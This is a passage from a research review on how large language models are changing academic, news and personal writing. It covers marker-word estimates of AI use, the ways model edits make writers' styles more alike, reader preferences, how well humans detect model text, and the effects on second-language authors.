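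| Source | Texts | Method | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | PubMed abstracts | Gap for sets of words | At least 13.5% |
| Kousha and Thelwall | PMC full papers | Gap for one word | At least 16% |
| Liang and colleagues | Abstracts, September | Comparison with model-written text | 23% in computer science preprints, 9% in Nature journals |
| Siler | Full papers from four publishers | Change in the rate of marker words | 36% |
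| Holzwarth and colleagues | PMC papers | Gap divided by 1 − p_human | 31% of abstracts, 52% of full papers |

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods count different things. The figures in the first two rows are minimums, and full papers give higher figures than abstracts because a model may have edited only one section.

Holzwarth and colleagues argue that the 57% figure in Siler's *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* article is too low, because the method assumes that human and model-assisted papers use marker words at rates that do not overlap. Topaz and Bahl also criticise the article. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, they argue that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many papers involved a model, and that researchers should not use it to identify what makes authors adopt one.

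The second part of the objection applies to Siler's finding that lower-ranked institutions use more of this language than elite universities. That difference would also appear if both groups used AI equally but authors at elite universities were better at removing marker words. Kobak and colleagues raised the same problem about native speakers.

Calibration would require papers whose use of AI is known. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of one ophthalmology journal, comes close. Articles that disclosed AI writing help used marker words more densely in their discussion sections than other articles did, while the density of ordinary academic words showed no detectable difference. This supports the link between marker words and model use, but it isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because the other articles may include some written with undisclosed AI help.

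### Korean abstracts

The Korean study applied the excess-vocabulary method to 398,296 abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026, counting all forms of a word together. Word frequencies barely changed in 2023. Marker words started to become more common in late 2024, increased steeply through 2025 and levelled off in mid-2026. Everyday words became less common at the same time.

| Meaning of the Korean word | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 | Expected in 2026 |
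|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest, imply | 4.6% | 13.0% | 21.4% | 5.3% |
| Be confirmed | 6.2% | 12.3% | 21.5% | 7.4% |
| Structural | 2.4% | 6.9% | 15.1% | 2.5% |
| Look into | 6.5% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| A lot | 4.4% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 4.0% |

Unlike the simulation by Holzwarth and colleagues, the Korean study tested the extrapolation by running the method on years before ChatGPT, when the correct answer was zero. For sets of words, the false gap was never more than 2.9 percentage points, even when extrapolating four years ahead. To avoid choosing words that had risen by chance, the study also selected words in one half of the journals and measured them in the other. The resulting lower bound was 7.8% for 2024, 20.6% for 2025 and 33.0% for 2026. On the same abstracts, the estimator of Holzwarth and colleagues gave 72.1% for 2026, more than double the lower bound.

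Changes in subject matter could explain part of the gap. Counting only the words that three language models all classified as stylistic reduced it from 33.0 to 14.7 points. But comparing each 2026 abstract with the most similar earlier one from the same journal gave a gap of 34.1 points. The two checks give different estimates of how much of the change is purely stylistic, but a gap remains in both.

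Translation from English does not seem to explain the change either. Most of the articles also have an English abstract, and marker words appeared in those abstracts about a year earlier. The Korean vocabulary still shifted, though less strongly, in articles whose English abstracts contained no marker words.

To test whether models produce these words, the study generated 1,437 Korean abstracts with models from three companies. Most of the words that had risen in real abstracts were also common in the generated ones. "Structural" was an exception. It appeared in at most 6% of the generated abstracts under any condition, well below its share of real abstracts in 2026, so something other than these models and prompts must have contributed to its rise.

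The frequency of marker words also depended on whether the model drafted or edited the text. The word for "suggest" appeared in 27% of the normal-length abstracts that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna drafted from titles. When the model only polished 100 real abstracts from 2019, the share containing the word rose from 9% to 11%. Counts of marker words can therefore miss much of the light editing that models do, because p_LLM is far below 1 for lightly edited text.

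Marker words also go out of date. The share of abstracts containing the Korean word for "contribute" rose to 11.9% in 2025 and fell to 7.8% in 2026. The word appeared in 77% of drafts from the older gpt-4o-mini and about 5% of drafts from the newer gpt-5.6-luna. A fixed list, such as the 379 English words selected in 2024, will probably become less sensitive as authors move to newer models.

### News in 34 languages and the wider web

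The evidence outside academic writing is broader but weaker. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its continuations with the original endings. In English, forms of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. Besides verbs meaning "emphasize", the model overused nouns meaning "importance" in 20 languages and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18.

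Juzek then tracked the 20 most overused content words in each language in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their combined frequency rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, with an average change of +15.1%. It rose by 25.5% in English and 88.9% in Romanian. Comparison words, which the model and people used about equally often, fell by 4.5% on average. The changes in overused words are far smaller than those in scientific English, perhaps because journalists usually write in a language they know very well.

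All 34 changes were statistically significant, including the eight decreases, but significance means little in samples this large. The mix of news sources also varied from year to year, and Juzek lacked the information to correct for this. The average increase falls to 9.9% if the lists include the 50 most overused words in each language instead of the top 20. The lists are also somewhat specific to GPT models. The ranking of overused English words correlated at 0.85 with the ranking for Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but at only 0.46 with the ranking for Google's Gemini.

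Korean was one of the languages in which the words became less common in Juzek's news data, with a drop of 22.2%. This does not necessarily conflict with the Korean abstracts, where the words started to become more common only in late 2024, just as the news data ended.

In a sample of 490,000 English-language web pages, Pew Research Center found that the frequency of words from a list typical of AI rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26.0 in early 2026. The use of em dashes roughly doubled. All the pages date from after the release of ChatGPT, so the increase can't be compared with an earlier trend.

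### People who adopt or avoid marker words

All these methods attribute the excess to text that a model wrote or edited. But someone who has read "delve" in many chatbot answers may start to use the word without a model's help.

Speech is a good place to look for changes in people's own word choice, because people usually talk without a model's help. The Korean study describes work by Yakura and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and academic talks. They compared the frequency of each word that ChatGPT favours with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other time series chosen to match the word's earlier trend. The use of words such as "delve" rose abruptly in spontaneous English speech after ChatGPT's release.

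Some speakers may have prepared their talks with a chatbot, so unscripted conversation is a stricter test. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) examines such conversation to see whether the changes extend beyond the direct use of AI tools. Juzek cites both studies as evidence that speech has moved towards words that models prefer.

Some people avoid words associated with AI. Geng and Trotta found that "delve" became less common in academic abstracts after it became widely known as a sign of ChatGPT, while less well-known marker words kept increasing in frequency. Writers may have stopped using "delve" or started deleting it from a model's suggestions. Newer models also use the word much less, so human avoidance doesn't explain the whole decline.

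Adoption and avoidance bias the estimates in opposite directions. Suppose that people writing without help had come to use "these" in 40% of abstracts instead of the predicted 33%. The lower bound for December 2025 would fall from 25% to 17%. If they had come to avoid the word, using it in only 25%, the bound would rise to 33%. The observed share of abstracts containing "these" would be 50% in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Holzwarth and colleagues say they don't know which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing.

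The way marker words cluster gives some support to that view. Kousha and Thelwall found that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" in the same papers rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024, according to infoDOCKET's *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025). Among Korean abstracts from 2026, 7.3% of those with a rising marker word used the older verb for "take a look at", compared with 12.7% of those without one. There was no such difference in 2019.

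A model that rewrites a whole text adds several of these words at once and removes plainer ones. If people were picking up the words one at a time, the words would probably be spread more evenly across papers. But an author who has learned the whole style could make the same changes as a model, and we can't tell the two apart from word counts alone.

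## Effects on writers and readers

Controlled studies can separate the effects of using a model from those of imitating its style, because the researchers know who had access to a model and often have the text from before the model changed it.

### Essays written with a model's help

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 did not use it, used it for advice, or had it generate a small part of the text. The other 27 had it generate a large part. The line between a small and a large part was 40% of the text.

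The heavy users' essays had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than those of people who wrote alone. They also relied more on statistics and expert opinion and less on personal experience. The share of essays that GPT-4o classified as taking no side was 69% higher among heavy users. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone were with theirs.

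Access to the model was randomly assigned, but participants who had it chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, which could explain some of the neutral essays. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 in the control group would avoid this problem but give smaller differences. If the light users wrote like the control group, the average drop in pronouns across all 55 would be about 25%. Self-selection is less likely to explain the grammatical changes, since they match the style that instruction-tuned models produce on their own.

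### Edits to finished essays

Abdulhai and colleagues tested what happens when AI models revise essays that people wrote. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to making only the necessary corrections. The table shows how the drafts changed.

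| Part of speech | Students' own revision | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | −40% to −60% | −31% to −56% |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | +57% to +90% | +40% to +87% |

Asking the models for minimal edits made only a modest difference. The models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. On a measure of the distance between two sets of word frequencies, where 0 means identical, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's were above 0.7.

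Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that America is not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

The instructions were partly contradictory, because the prompt asks for minimal edits while an expert's comments may call for new evidence. But the students had the same comments and changed much less. The models also altered the emotional tone even more without the comments, so the comments are unlikely to be the main cause of the changes. The essays all concern one topic, and none of the three models was its developer's most capable, so the shifts may differ in size for other texts and models.

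Models may also affect professional judgements. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detector had attributed to a model. The reviews attributed to a model gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews, and commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility. The paper's abstract reports a difference of a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.30.

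### How averages can rise while writers become more alike

Suppose three writers have TTRs of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and a model that edits their texts usually writes at 0.60. If it moves each text halfway towards its own level, the new ratios are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The average has risen from 0.50 to 0.55, so the writing looks richer, but the gap between the first and last writer has halved. In general,

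new score = (1 − k) × old score + k × m

where m is the model's usual score and k is the share of the distance that each text moves. The average moves towards m, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is multiplied by (1 − k)². With k at 0.5, three-quarters of the variance disappears.

A model's edits can raise the average ratio without making writers more alike, for example by adding 0.05 to every writer's ratio. If only some people used a model, the variance could rise for a time as their ratios moved away from those of non-users. Researchers therefore have to measure the variance to find out whether writers are becoming more alike.

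Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, did this with five features of each text:

- its TTR
- its use of words that occur only once
- Shannon's measure of diversity
- Simpson's index, the probability that two randomly chosen words are the same
- the average distance between grammatically linked words

They calculated the variance of each feature across each month's texts, then averaged the five variances. A low result means the month's texts resemble one another, whether their vocabulary is rich or poor. After ChatGPT's release, the monthly averages of the features rose while their variances fell.

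### Online writing before and after ChatGPT

The texts were 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch and 80,238 abstracts of computer science preprints, all from 2018 or later. Sourati and colleagues fitted the monthly variance with a trend line that could jump when ChatGPT came out and change slope afterwards.

The variance fell in all three collections. In the preprint abstracts, it was already falling before ChatGPT's release and fell nearly three times as fast afterward. In the Reddit stories, it had no clear trend before the release and fell after it. In the news articles, most of the drop came at once. Reporters probably started using ChatGPT gradually, so a sudden drop could have another cause, such as a change in what the site published.

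The researchers also used a detector to estimate the share of texts written by a model each month. That share helped predict later changes in variance for Reddit and the preprints, but not for news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used 20 months of earlier values for both series, so it fitted about 40 coefficients to about 60 months of data. Text length may also have an influence, because TTR and Shannon's measure both depend on it and their variance would fall if texts became more similar in length.

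Sourati and colleagues got more direct evidence by having three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 preprint abstracts from before ChatGPT. The table shows how the variance between texts changed under two of the prompts.

| Model | Prompt | Preprint abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Improve grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
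| Gemini Pro | Improve grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Improve grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variance fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although the 16% drop was not statistically significant. By the formula above, a 21% drop would mean the model moved each text about a tenth of the way towards the model's usual score, and a 51% drop would mean it moved each text about three-tenths of the way. Llama's grammar edits made the abstracts more varied, so convergence depends on the model and the prompt. All three models are several generations old.

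Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserves the core meaning. In 87% of comparisons, the original and rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. This seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that rewriting changed arguments. The two studies used different prompts and texts, but the measure may also matter, since two texts about the same subject can have very similar embeddings even if their conclusions differ.

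### Losing clues to the author

People's word choice contains faint clues to their age, politics and personality. To test whether these clues survive rewriting, Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on original texts by writers with known traits, then applied them to versions rewritten by language models. The F1 score fell by 0.05 to 0.09 for every trait. For age group it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from guessing. For gender it fell from 0.69 to 0.62, where guessing would give about 0.50. The errors were also skewed, with the classifiers more often taking the writers of rewritten texts to be older, male and Democratic.

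The classifiers were trained only on original texts, so part of the drop could come from applying them to an unfamiliar style. Training new ones on rewritten texts would show how much information the rewriting removed. Sourati and colleagues also report that rewriting erased some known links between words and traits, but several of these changes are tiny. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough that it was no longer statistically significant.

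Whether losing these clues is harmful depends on who uses them. Psychologists use them to study mental health, but employers or governments could use them to profile people.

### Student reports

Writers can also move towards a model's style without having it write the whole text. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke et al., 2026) examined 1,619 reports from an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University between 2021 and 2025. Students chose from the same four datasets every semester, so new topics can't explain the changes in their writing.

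Present participles and word length increased most, each by about 0.9 standard deviations. "Enhance" occurred 14 times in the reports from 2021 and 2022 and 122 times in those from 2024 and 2025, while "underscore" went from 0 to 35. The reports also became somewhat more like articles by professional statisticians, but mostly in features that models share with the statisticians. The features most typical of the statisticians, such as passives without a named agent, became less common.

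The change was largest at the beginning and end of the reports. A classifier estimated the probability that parts of each report belonged with the earlier student reports. For the last fifth of a report, roughly the discussion, the average was 75% in reports from before ChatGPT and 61% in recent ones. For the middle fifth, which mainly covers methods, the averages were 97% and 94%. Very few recent reports looked entirely like model text. Students may therefore have used models for particular sections or edited what the models wrote, though they could also have picked up the style from reading. The study measured a shift in the average style, so it doesn't show that students now write more like one another.

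### What readers prefer

A more uniform style could still be easier to read. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, tested this in computational linguistics. They compared 20,259 papers from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to 2024. They also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022, using prompts that their colleagues and students had used.

They narrowed about 1,000 linguistic features to the 24 that most reliably separated the two periods. Many of the same differences appeared between the original passages and GPT-3.5's improved versions, which had longer words, more adverbial clauses and more commas, but fewer brackets and conjunctions and a somewhat less diverse vocabulary. The features explained 29% of the variation between original and improved passages but only 5.6% of that between the two periods, as one would expect if models had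 edited only some of the later papers.

Twenty researchers then compared 200 of the pairs without being told which version was which. Two people judged each pair. The table shows their preferences on a scale from −2 (a strong preference for the original) to 2 (a strong preference for GPT-3.5's version).

| Quality | Average preference | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
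| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 |

On average, readers slightly preferred the improved versions, although the result for trustworthiness narrowly missed statistical significance. Some people clearly preferred the originals for authenticity and trustworthiness.

The study does not show which features affected the reading experience. Readers found GPT-3.5's versions clearer, and those versions had longer words, but Miletić and Falk did not test whether passages with longer words got higher ratings. Better-ordered sentences could explain the greater clarity, and longer words might even have reduced it. The researchers also chose the pairs from the 300 in which the two versions differed most and removed flawed ones, so ordinary polishing may have a smaller effect.

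In interviews, five of the participants were generally negative about model-written text. Miletić and Falk contrast this with the positive ratings, but all 20 participants gave those ratings, and the five may have liked the improved passages less than the others did. The interviewees were not confident in their guesses about which passages a model had written.

### Who can recognise model text

Their uncertainty is typical. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or AI had written short self-descriptions. Their accuracy was 50% to 52%, about the same as chance. Readers of poetry did slightly worse than chance, at 46.6%, and rated AI poems higher than human poems for rhythm and beauty. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

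Results for news are similar. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers who rated whether a person or a machine had written a text gave human and model news almost the same ratings, with an effect size of 0.04. People who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 it declined and readers increasingly labelled texts as fake, probably from fatigue.

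The classifier by Kendro and colleagues labelled nearly all essays correctly, mainly from how soon words recur. A program can add this up over hundreds of words, but a reader is unlikely to track it. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that inexperienced readers also looked for the wrong signs, taking any fancy word or neutral tone as evidence of a model, whereas experienced readers knew which particular words models overuse.

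Russell and colleagues had nine people judge 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such studies, including one in which university lecturers judged academic writing. The table compares the results.

| Readers | Model texts recognised | Human texts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 63 university lecturers | 57% | 64% |
| 4 people who rarely or never write with models | 57% | 48% |
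| 5 people who often write with models | 93% | 96% |

The five experienced readers then judged 240 more articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro and some that a model had rewritten to avoid detection. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once. The readers received no training or feedback.

Individually, the readers were less reliable. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human author and recognised none of the articles that o1-pro wrote under instructions to sound human. Another, who relied heavily on words that OpenAI's models use often, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round that tested Claude. Vocabulary was the most common clue, mentioned in 53% of explanations, ahead of sentence structure at 36%. It also misled readers when human authors used words such as "delve" and "crucial". Since newer models overuse different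 words, readers need to update their knowledge of which words to look for.

The study shows that some people can recognise model text very well, but not that they learn to do so by using ChatGPT. Russell and colleagues found one person who excelled at the task, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. These people edit or write professionally or regularly, and that experience may matter as much as their use of models.

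Readers may notice differences that don't show up in linguistic measures. Tabach (*Can Humans Detect AI?*, 2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that a detector would check the result. Other people then compared pairs of texts, one from each group, and judged the warned writer's text to be the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. Lexical diversity, sentence structure and pronouns did not differ measurably between the groups. But with so few writers, one or two unusually personal pieces could produce the preference, and the study could detect only large differences in the measured features.

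### Benefits and costs for second-language writers

Researchers who write in a second language have the most to gain from a model that polishes English. *Large language models reshape the language of science* compared 2.47 million abstracts by authors with Chinese names at Chinese institutions with 331,000 by authors with English names at American and British ones. In 2024 the Chinese group's abstracts changed more. Their words became about 0.1 characters longer on average relative to the other group, their share of nouns, verbs and adjectives rose, and their sentences became shorter. There was no significant effect on lexical diversity, measured by MTLD. Abstracts by Japanese and Korean authors changed in much the same way, while those by German and French authors changed little or inconsistently.

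These figures understate the effect of models if American and British authors use them too, because the comparison subtracts any change that both groups share. When the researchers had models polish abstracts from 2020, both groups' texts shifted towards a denser style, but the differences between Chinese authors and American and British authors largely remained. This is compatible with the lower variance that Sourati and colleagues found, since individual texts can become more similar while the averages of two groups stay apart.

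Second-language authors whose vocabulary became more complex also increased their output of papers relative to native speakers. Language models could have caused this by saving time or by making papers more acceptable to journals. But ambitious authors might both publish more and adopt new tools sooner, and the study had no data on who used a model.

*Examining Scientific Writing Styles from the Perspective of Linguistic Complexity* (2018) found only marginal differences in vocabulary and grammar between native and non-native authors in more than 150,000 articles published from 2006 to 2015. Those articles had already been through peer review and perhaps professional editing. Language models are therefore more likely to help non-native authors mainly by reducing work and expense before publication, or by getting papers published that would otherwise have failed, than by visibly improving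 the average published article.

Polishing text with AI may also protect writers from false accusations. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that in the test where detectors flagged genuine TOEFL essays as AI-generated, the essays ironically looked more human to the detectors after the researchers improved them with AI. Such detectors give honest second-language writers a reason to use a model.

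The drawbacks are harder to compare, because the evidence that writers lose their voice comes from native speakers. Someone who struggles to express an idea in English might find that a polished version sounds more like them, but none of these studies examined this. Denser abstracts may also be harder for people outside the field to follow. *Large language models reshape the language of science* found that scientific vocabulary moved further from that of newspapers and online discussion in 2024, but it did not test whether readers understood less.

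The case for polishing text with a model is fairly strong for research papers, because their style is already conventional and specialist readers found the polished passages clearer. It is weaker for personal essays and fiction, where a distinctive voice is part of the purpose. The way people use the model also matters. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who used a model mainly for information and advice wrote essays similar in content to those written without one, and they did not report losing their own voice.
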